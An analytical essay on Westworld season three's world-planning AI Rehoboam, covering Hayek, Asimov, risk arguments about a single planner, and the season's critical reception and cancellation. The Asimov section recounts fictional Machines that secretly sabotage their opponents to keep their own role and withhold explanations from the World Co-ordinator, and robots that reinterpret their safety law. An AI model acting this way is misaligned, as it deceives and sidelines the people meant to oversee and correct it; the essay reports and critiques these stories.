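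Isaac Asimov gave an example of such knowledge in a 1950 story about machines that run the world economy. Cotton buyers judge a bale by pulling out a tuft, feeling it, listening to it crackle and touching it with their tongues. They cannot explain how they reach their verdict, so nobody can enter their knowledge into the machines. Engineers today might try to get around this by training a model on thousands of tufts and the buyers' verdicts. In cases like this, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig have a point against Hayek.

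Knowledge that doesn't exist yet is a harder problem for Rehoboam. Caleb might turn out to be a good engineer, but nobody will find out while Rehoboam keeps him from trying. *Knowledge Collapse*, a February 2026 working paper by Acemoglu and co-authors, describes a related danger. According to joseluischavezcalva's summary, moderately accurate AI advice helps people in the paper's model, but very accurate advice makes them stop producing the knowledge that everyone shares. The paper even suggests making AI's answers less precise on purpose. A planner that was always right might therefore gradually run out of new knowledge to learn from.

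Hayek's argument, like Mill's, is weaker when applied to preventing catastrophes. A planner may only have to know about one plot to stop a bomb, but it has to know millions of people's talents and wishes to assign everybody a suitable job.

### Asimov's Machines

The story "The Evitable Conflict" is the closest thing in older science fiction to a defence of Serac. Like season three, it takes place in the 2050s. Four regional governments have replaced the nations, and computers called the Machines direct the economy. Stephen Byerley, the World Co-ordinator, worries about small failures that should not happen. A steel company has produced too much, a canal is two months late, and a mercury mine in Spain is in trouble. He finds that people connected with these failures belong to the Society for Humanity, which opposes the Machines. He suspects them of disobeying the Machines and plans to ban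 the society.

The robot psychologist Susan Calvin tells him that the Machines must be causing the failures deliberately, because they know which managers tend to disobey and adjust their instructions to allow for it. All robots in Asimov's stories obey a First Law against harming human beings. The Machines have extended it to humanity as a whole, and they reason that losing the Machines would harm humanity most. They are therefore causing just enough trouble to move their opponents out of important positions, as when one man loses his factory but gets another job.

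Byerley objects that humanity has then lost its say in its own future. Calvin answers that it never had one, because it was always at the mercy of the weather, the economy and war. He calls this horrible, and she replies, "Perhaps how wonderful!" Her answer is clever but too quick, because the Machines choose victims for their opinions, which a drought cannot do.

*Political Centralization in the Asimovian Canon* (Reger, 2025) shows that Asimov sympathized with central government throughout his life. In a 1987 editorial, Asimov wrote that either a distant bureaucrat or the neighbourhood bully was going to govern him, and "I vote for the distant bureaucrat". Rehoboam would complicate that choice because it is as distant as the bureaucrat but interferes in people's lives as closely as the bully.

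The Machines are much gentler than Serac, who freezes his opponents. They are gentle because Asimov built the First Law into their brains, so the story assumes that the planner will stay benevolent. Shmoop's *I, Robot "The Evitable Conflict" Summary* mentions that people built each generation of computers with the help of the last, so no purely human check of their benevolence is possible. When Byerley asks the Machines about the failures, they reply that the matter "admits of no explanation", and Calvin takes this to mean that the truth would make people unhappy.

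Asimov's later fiction suggests two ways in which such a law could go wrong. In "That Thou Art Mindful of Him" (1974), two robots conclude that they are more rational than people and so have a better claim to the word "human". They could then obey a law against harming humans while caring only about robots. In *Robots and Empire* (1985), as Reger recounts, a robot allows a plot to make the Earth slowly uninhabitable because this will push people to settle the galaxy, which he thinks is best for humanity. In both cases the planner keeps its benevolent goal, but people living on Earth could be worse off.

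### One planner's mistakes

A benevolent planner can also be wrong. Suppose that a hundred countries each choose how to run their schools, and that any choice has a 10% chance of being disastrous. On average, ten countries will ruin their schools. A single planner who chooses for all of them has a 10% chance of ruining all hundred. The average damage is the same at first, but the ten unlucky countries can copy the other ninety, while people under the single planner have nobody to copy and may not realise that their schools are bad. Bostrom himself raises this objection to world government. He writes that a regime captured by a harmful ideology might never allow the experiments that would reveal a better way.

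The result is different if a single failure would kill everyone. Suppose each of the hundred countries has a 1% chance of letting somebody release a virus that wipes out humanity. If these chances are independent, the chance that at least one country fails is 63%. A single planner with a 10% chance of failing would be much safer, even though it is ten times as likely to fail as any one country.

This distinction seems to me to be the main weakness in Serac's position.

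Serac uses the danger of nuclear war to justify controlling people's jobs and marriages. But a single failure to prevent nuclear war could be enough to end civilization, whereas people can learn from one another's failures in work and marriage.

The argument about small risks also counts against him. If a yearly risk of 1% makes catastrophe likely over 125 years, then a planner with a 1% chance each year of turning cruel, going mad or losing control to somebody worse is just as likely to fail in that time. Serac loses control of Rehoboam within an hour to Caleb, whom he was about to have killed.

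According to *Review of Westworld, season 4* (Meinecke, 2023), the fourth season ends with the extinction of all intelligent life on Earth. Hosts cause this extinction, not free human beings, so it does not prove Rehoboam right. The host version of Charlotte Hale tries to create a perfect world for hosts at humanity's expense. Her enforcer, a host copy of William, who was once the most violent of the park's guests, then takes control of both humans and hosts and makes them kill one another. This would have been harder if nobody had been able to control them all at once.

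### A machine against revolution

Barría-Rodríguez places Serac in a tradition much older than AI. He calls Rehoboam the ultimate machine of counterrevolution and sees in it the ideas of three thinkers who feared disorder. Thomas Hobbes, who lived through the English Civil War, argued that people owe obedience to whoever protects them, and that war results when everyone follows their own opinion of good and evil. Edmund Burke, the British critic of the French Revolution, held that people who cannot restrain their own appetites need an outside power to do it. Joseph de Maistre, a royalist from Savoy, wanted the opposite of a revolution rather than a revolution in the other direction. Serac saw Paris destroyed, and Barría-Rodríguez notes that conservative thought often begins with a shock of this kind.

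The comparison with Hobbes works best, because Serac offers the same bargain of protection for obedience. But Hobbes's subjects know that they have a ruler, and they can tell when he has stopped protecting them. Burke is harder to cite in Serac's defence, because he distrusted people who redesigned society from a theory, as the two brothers do when they replace the world's institutions with a computer. Barría-Rodríguez notes that conservatives since Burke have rejected rational plans imposed from above, but adds that a conservative living in the 2050s might still defend Rehoboam as the established order. On this view, Burke would have opposed building the machine and might also have opposed deleting it overnight.

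Barría-Rodríguez then asks whether the people Rehoboam fails have a right to destroy a system that works for others. By his account, half of humanity received no bad news when Dolores released the profiles, and these people help maintain a world with less poverty and war. The release led to suicides, looting, murders and a stock market crash, and many of the victims had presumably done nothing to Caleb.

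Part of the case for Dolores is that Rehoboam helped cause the failures of the people it then excluded, so their lack of success doesn't show that they matter less. They also have no milder way to object, because they can't vote against Rehoboam or appeal against a profile. This gives them a strong claim to end its control over their own lives, but a weaker claim to end any protection it gives everyone else against war.

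### Other orders Caleb could have given

Caleb had options besides Serac's rule and deletion. Once he had command of Rehoboam, he could have told it to stop interfering with jobs and marriages but keep warning governments about wars. He could have asked it for a plan to hand over its work gradually. Bostrom suggests that a surveillance system might require several independent bodies to agree before it acts, and Caleb could have tried to set up something similar. He could also have waited, since he could still have deleted the machine a week later but could not restore it once it was deleted.

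The best defence of Caleb's decision to erase Rehoboam is that he might not have had time to build safeguards. Serac's guards had controlled the building minutes earlier, the city was on fire, and the next person to take command might have been worse than Serac. Because Rehoboam could be used to rule the world, it would have remained dangerous for as long as somebody could steal it.

Caleb, however, gives a different reason, which is that the world deserves a choice. He then makes the choice himself. Dolores had picked him because he talked his fellow soldiers out of raping hosts while they were training in one of the Delos parks. The Spool's *"Westworld" season 3 finale questions the nature of its programming* finds it awkward that a robot selected the champion of free will in advance. His conduct in the park is good evidence that he is decent, but it is little evidence of how well he can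 judge a forecast of extinction.

Dolores is something of a benevolent planner too. In the interview with TheWrap, Denise Thé compared her to a child who grows up and decides to take care of a parent. Dolores hides much of her plan from Caleb and decides for humanity that it should be free. Unlike Serac, she gives up her power once she has used it, so people can at least make their own decisions afterwards. But people who wanted to keep Rehoboam's protection against war had no say in its deletion, just as Caleb had no say in his profile.

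## How critics and scholars received the change

Caleb deletes Rehoboam in the season finale, "Crisis Theory", which got worse reviews than any other episode of *Westworld*. Rotten Tomatoes' *Season 3* page counts 73% of critics' reviews of the season as positive, but the site gives the finale only 45%. Reviewers who disliked the season blamed very different things, and many of their complaints would apply to any badly told story, not just one about a forecasting machine.

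### Scores and audiences

Rotten Tomatoes reports the share of reviews it considers favourable, however mild the praise. Metacritic averages critics' scores out of 100 and gives some critics more weight than others. The last column of the table shows the average American audience for an episode's first broadcast.

| Season | Positive reviews on Rotten Tomatoes | Average mark there | Metacritic | First-night audience |
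|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (2016) | 87% of 384 | 8.15 / 10 | 74 | 1.82 million |
| 2 (2018) | 86% of 470 | 7.9 / 10 | 76 | 1.57 million |
| 3 (2020) | 73% of 223 | 7.05 / 10 | 64 | 0.81 million |
| 4 (2022) | 75% of 57 | 5.9 / 10 | 64 | 0.35 million |

The approval percentages can be misleading. Season four's is two points higher than season three's, but with only 57 reviews that is a difference of about one review, and season four's average mark is more than a point lower. The fifth episode of season three, "Genre", in which Dolores releases the profiles, got 68%, less than the season as a whole, but its average mark of 7.71 was higher than the season's because the critics who liked it gave it high marks. Approval then fell to 53% for "Passed Pawn", where Caleb learns that he was an outlier, and to 45% for the finale. Each of these episodes had only 19 or 20 reviews, so the number of favourable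 reviews fell from 13 to 10 and then 9.

Many reviewers wrote before they could have seen the weaker episodes. Empire, for example, based its verdict on the first four. Viewers liked the season less than critics did, giving it 61% on Rotten Tomatoes, compared with 93% for the first season and 76% for the second. In Jezebel's *Westworld's Season Finale Was a Sweet Release From Itself*, the reviewer said her disappointment came entirely from what the first two seasons had led her to expect.

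First-night audiences for season three ranged from 0.77 to 0.90 million, about half of what season two had drawn. Most of the missing viewers never saw Rehoboam, because the audience had already fallen from 1.56 million for the season-two finale to 0.90 million for the season-three premiere, almost 21 months later. It then held steady through the finale, which had 0.89 million. The next big fall came between seasons, when season four opened with 0.33 million. Disappointment with Caleb's story may have caused some of that, but two more years had passed and more people had moved to streaming, which these figures leave out.

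The season received 11 Emmy nominations, including one each for Newton and Wright. Most of the others were for technical and creative work. Even hostile reviewers tended to praise the acting and the look of the city.

### What reviewers liked

Season two had jumped between periods with little warning, and many critics were relieved that they could follow season three. Deggans (2020) made this his main point on American public radio, in *In Its 3rd Season, 'Westworld' Is Less Confusing, More Entertaining*. Surette, in *Westworld Season 3 Review*, thought the show had become more user-friendly and the mistakes of season two were gone. Abigail Nussbaum, whose essay *Deus Ex* is one of the harshest long reviews, conceded that the season answers its riddles promptly. For example, Maeve wakes up in what seems to be a park with a Second World War theme, and the same episode reveals that it is a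 simulation.

Other critics missed the show's earlier confusion. Daniel D'Addario, quoted by Primetimer, thought that crisp, straightforward storytelling would satisfy fans but limited the show's power. Kevin Fallon of *The Daily Beast* complained that the simpler version was no fun either, though he admitted that he sounded like Goldilocks. But Berman (2020), in *Westworld Season 3 Is Hard Reset That Feels Like a Long Con*, found the show as opaque as ever, and CNN's Brian Lowry called it increasingly incomprehensible.

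Critics who disagree about how confusing season three is could all be right. Its scenes mostly happen in order, which makes each episode easier to follow, but viewers still have to remember who is a host, which hosts are copies of Dolores, and whether a dead character is really dead. Lowry complained about this, but it is unrelated to Rehoboam, whose purpose Dolores explains clearly in the third episode.

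Critics also liked the wider setting. Empire's Kambole Campbell gave the season four stars out of five. He found the writing blunt, quoting Caleb's remark that the people in charge had built the world as a game and rigged it so they always won. But he thought a rigged human world was a compelling new angle.

Even Nussbaum was impressed by the idea that ordinary people live much as the hosts do, calling it "a brilliant expansion of the show's central conceit", at least on paper. In her reading, the series had always presented hosts and humans as nearly alike, except that the economy treats hosts as disposable, and season three shows that it treats most humans the same way. The season's admirers and its severest critics agree about this idea more than about anything else.

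### Complaints about the drama

Most of the objections in The A.V. Club's *Westworld offers a shallow hope for the future* concern the drama, and a better script could have met them without changing what Rehoboam is. The reviewer enjoyed the first few episodes but was checking the time by the last fight between Dolores and Maeve, finding the characters too thin for anyone to care who won. The reviewer also objected that Caleb's big choice amounted to following a friendly robot's instructions, and that the season took eight episodes to conclude that people and robots should choose their own fates, a conclusion already reached in the first two seasons and in a century of science fiction.

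The reviewer particularly disliked the way the finale handles Caleb's past. For most of the episode, viewers have reason to suspect that he took part in raping hosts during his army training, but he turns out to have stopped the other soldiers. The reviewer would have preferred real doubt about him. The lack of it also weakens the season's treatment of prediction, because Rehoboam had judged Caleb to be a bad risk. If he had done something terrible by choice, viewers would have had to consider whether the machine was right about him and whether he deserved a chance anyway. He does kidnap people and shoot his best friend, but he remains easy to forgive because the series blames this on Incite and its drugs.

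Ben Travers of IndieWire complained that the characters hardly develop because the season never has them "question the nature of their own reality". This question had driven the first season, in which Dolores slowly works out that her memories are real and her life is staged. Collider noticed the same change but objected to it less. It describes Maeve wondering whether she will always have to help people when she would rather have peace, and Dolores realising that her role is to be the villain. Both have stopped looking for where their loops began and have accepted them.

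Travers is slightly unfair, because Caleb, though human, has a false memory of how his friend died, a problem the hosts also have. But Solomon explains the truth to him in a single episode, without Caleb having to work it out himself, and he is soon on his way to Los Angeles. Nussbaum thinks the whole season works like this. In its big moments, somebody, usually Dolores or Serac, explains the situation to Maeve or Caleb, and an episode later somebody explains a new one. She also can't find where Dolores, who had wanted to protect hosts from humans, starts to care about freeing humans.

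Nussbaum illustrates the show's style with a scene in which Dolores arrives at a party in a short black dress and pulls at the fabric, which unfolds into a glittering ballgown. Either dress would suit the party, nobody is chasing her, and the change doesn't make her harder to recognise. Nussbaum doesn't mind a scene that exists only to look good, but she thinks too much of *Westworld* is like this.

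David Sims of *The Atlantic* thought the season had a worthy subject but a poor villain. Primetimer's *Westworld hasn't been able to fix its villain problem* quotes his account of how the villain changed from human cruelty in the first season to the company that spied on its guests in the second and a room-sized computer in the third. He accepted that the power of companies with so much information is unsettling, but wrote that "big data simply doesn't make for a compelling onscreen villain".

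Rehoboam's ordinary methods are hard to film. Caleb mostly experiences them as rejections from employers, and many of its victims never notice them. The writers gave it a human representative, Serac, who can threaten a president across a table. Sims's rule still seems too broad, because Nolan had already made a similar machine frightening in *Person of Interest*. That machine, Samaritan, also watches everyone through data, but its agents hunt characters viewers have known for years. A commenter on The A.V. Club's review wrote that the fall of Serac and Rehoboam didn't have a hundredth of the impact of Samaritan's. A single comment is weak evidence, but the difference it describes lies in the storytelling, because the two machines are so alike.

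### Complaints about the idea

Inverse's critic objected to the premise, which a better script would not have fixed. The critic pointed out that, to be relevant, the show keeps its smaller inventions modest, with 3D printers and drones that viewers could recognise. Yet viewers must also accept that big data can completely predict and control humanity, which the critic found "hilariously short-sighted". The research on life outcomes supports the doubts about prediction. It gives less support to the doubts about control, because an employer can keep a man like Caleb poor with a very inaccurate score.

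Nussbaum accepts the machine for the sake of the story and asks whether the writers thought about what it would do. Besides her objection that successful people should have enjoyed their profiles, she raises four others, some better than others.

In the first episode, Dolores fights a running gun battle with armed men across Los Angeles. The streets are nearly empty and no police come, although Rehoboam supposedly monitors everyone. Nussbaum is right that this looks careless, but the story could easily explain it. The men work for the head of security at Incite, which owns the surveillance system and has good reason not to report its own men to the police, so the system protects people only when Incite wants it to.

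Nussbaum also noticed a contradiction about Charlotte Hale. In a flashback to the massacre at the park, the real Hale hides from the gunfire and records a message for her young son. Later, Serac identifies the new Hale as a host because she thinks of her family during a crisis, which the real Hale, according to Rehoboam, would never have done. Nussbaum asks whether this is a plot hole or a sign that the machine's analysis is worthless, and complains that the show treats the answer as unimportant.

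A third possibility, which would have suited the season very well, is that Rehoboam had no record of how Hale behaved when she thought she was about to die. She made her recording inside the park, on a host, and Incite never obtained Delos's files. In that case, Rehoboam made the ordinary statistical mistake of treating "never in the data" as "never". Serac reaches the correct conclusion from this false premise, so he has no reason to look for the mistake. The writers could have built an episode around this, but nobody in the series mentions it.

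Her best objection is that Rehoboam has been running society for years solely to protect humanity from itself, yet there are still wars, great inequality and people who can't get medical care. She suggests the show could have answered that an unequal society may be easier to control, and that rulers have always sent poor young men to war to keep them from causing trouble at home.

Inequality fits Serac's aims better than she allows. He wants humanity to survive, and it can survive for a long time with slums. A machine that pursues only this goal would reduce poverty where it might cause a revolt and ignore it elsewhere. The wars are harder to explain. Serac built his machine because a nuclear explosion destroyed Paris, so it seems odd that the machine would tolerate war, let alone send outliers into it. Perhaps it can keep small wars small, but no one in the season says so.

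Nussbaum's last objection, which gives her essay its title, is to Caleb's choice. *Deus Ex* is a computer game from 2000 in which the hero decides who will run the world. He can hand it to a secret elite, merge with an artificial intelligence and rule through it, or destroy the global communications network so that nobody can rule. She thinks the season copies this ending without earning it, because players have been through a great deal with the hero by then, while viewers barely know Caleb. As a result, she finds his alternatives, safety and freedom, equally meaningless.

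This is mostly a complaint about drama, but the comparison also shows how much the season left out. The game treats rule by an elite and rule by a machine as separate options. *Westworld* combines them in Serac, who takes instructions from Rehoboam through an earpiece. Nobody suggests to Caleb that he might keep the machine but remove Serac. That option would have made his choice harder and more interesting.

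### A more favourable reading

Faucheux (2021) gives the best defence of the season in *Review of WESTWORLD, Seasons 2-3*, in the journal of the Science Fiction Research Association. She needed two more viewings to appreciate it, and says her partner vowed never to watch the show again. She agrees that season three is weaker than the first two, but she admires the decision to leave the park for what she calls a nightmarish vision of corporate neoliberalism, and thinks the show deserves credit for taking the risk.

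Nussbaum finds the remaining poverty and illness unexplained, but Faucheux considers them central to the show's point. In her reading, competition has ruined nearly every human relationship in the series. Delos employees insult each other constantly, Caleb's friends are his partners in crime, and the families of William, Caleb and Liam have all broken apart. The police work for whoever pays them, and the surviving member of the Delos board mentions the massacre only because of its effect on the share price. A world like this would plausibly leave people poor and ill even with a clever machine in charge, because nobody has given the machine the goal of helping them.

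Faucheux describes Rehoboam as a system of eugenic population control that exists to maximise labour. "Eugenic" is a fair word for a machine that decides who may have children. The claim about labour is less convincing, since Rehoboam wastes Caleb's abilities by keeping him out of any job that needs training, and Serac cares much more about preventing extinction than about output. Faucheux also says that Rehoboam's predictions rely on data from the parks, but Serac spends much of the season trying to get that data.

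Faucheux is more persuasive about Dolores. The stolen pearls all turn out to hold copies of her, when the writers could have used popular characters from the park, and Faucheux calls this a stroke of genius. The copies start with the same mind and grow apart as they live in different bodies. The one in Hale's body comes to love Hale's family and turns against the original Dolores. Nussbaum, too, thinks this is probably the season's best story. It is also an implicit argument against Rehoboam, because it shows how far circumstances can change someone whose character seemed settled.

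Even Faucheux, a sympathetic scholar who has watched the season three times, calls Serac's plot "cartoonish at best". The show never explains what happened to Paris, so she finds it hard to believe in him as a person. She is also disappointed that Caleb's heroism consists of not abusing his power over the hosts. The argument about Rehoboam depends on these two characters, since Serac has to make the case for the machine and Caleb has to reject it. Neither convinces her, so the problem is not only that critics were impatient.

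### Season four and the cancellation

Season four, which HBO broadcast between June and August 2022, reverses the roles of hosts and humans. Seven years after Rehoboam's fall, the host version of Hale begins to infect people with an engineered virus that, over a generation, makes them obey sounds the hosts transmit. After she wins, the story jumps forward again to a New York where hosts visit for pleasure and humans follow scripts. A woman called Christina writes the scripts, believing that she is inventing characters for a video game company. She eventually discovers that she is a version of Dolores. The word "outlier" returns, now meaning a person on whom the virus doesn't work.

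The reversal is neat, but it loses what made Rehoboam worth comparing with anything real. Hale controls people's minds directly, which no employer or government can do. Season four was therefore much less relevant to viewers who had worried about algorithms after season three.

Meinecke, who reviewed the season for the same journal as Faucheux, compares it with Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot". In the play, robots destroy humanity and realise too late that they needed people to give them a purpose. Hale's hosts have a similar problem after their victory. Meinecke thinks the season raises interesting questions about what might replace humanity, but then falls back on familiar stories about love, family and self-knowledge.

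Critics were divided about whether the change was an improvement. Rotten Tomatoes' *Season 4* page quotes Hugo Rifkind of *The Times*, who had no idea what was going on but was enjoying the show again after a "listless" third season. Brian Tallerico of The Playlist was glad to see some of the playfulness return. The Ringer (2022) thought the show had learned to have fun with characters it would once have made needlessly mysterious. So others were happy to lose the clarity that some critics had praised in season three. By the finale, The A.V. Club found the series thrilling and mostly engaging, but with diminishing returns.

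HBO cancelled *Westworld* on 4 November 2022, a month after Nolan said he and Joy were discussing a fifth and final season with the network. The decision is easy to understand given the show's cost. Season four cost at least $160 million for eight episodes, or about $57 per episode for each first-night viewer, compared with about $5 in season one. The true cost per viewer was lower, because many people streamed the show later, but it had clearly risen a great deal. On 18 December, HBO's owner, Warner Bros. Discovery, which was cutting costs, removed all four seasons from HBO Max and planned to offer them to free channels with advertising.

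In their farewell, Nolan and Joy joked about having told stories about consciousness "before our AI overlords forbid us from doing so". OpenAI released ChatGPT 26 days after the cancellation, and the series disappeared from its network's streaming service just as millions of people were becoming interested in AI. This timing may be one reason Rehoboam never became as common a reference as HAL 9000 or Skynet.

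### Rehoboam's name since 2020

Writers still use the name Rehoboam occasionally. Barría-Rodríguez used it in 2021 to discuss conservative political thought, and Zarmsky used it to explain human rights law. A 2025 Semafor article about how Nolan had predicted AI credited *Person of Interest* rather than *Westworld*. Zinner's essay "Rehoboam by Accident" (2026) applies the name to AI assistants that draw conclusions about their users without telling them. As the title suggests, this can happen without anyone like Serac planning it. The comparison is probably more useful because it keeps the hidden file but drops the plan to save humanity, which very few of the many companies that keep files on people have.

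There is little evidence that the season influenced AI safety research. These writers use Rehoboam to illustrate arguments they could have made without it. Some of the research closest to the plot also predates the season. Bostrom published his paper on black balls in 2019, and Perdomo and his colleagues released the first paper on performative prediction in February 2020, a month before the season began. Later work on AI-enabled coups and gradual disempowerment draws on economics and political history and does not rely on the series.

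There is better evidence that AI developers influenced the show than the reverse, since Nolan had consulted some of them years before he and Joy invented Rehoboam.
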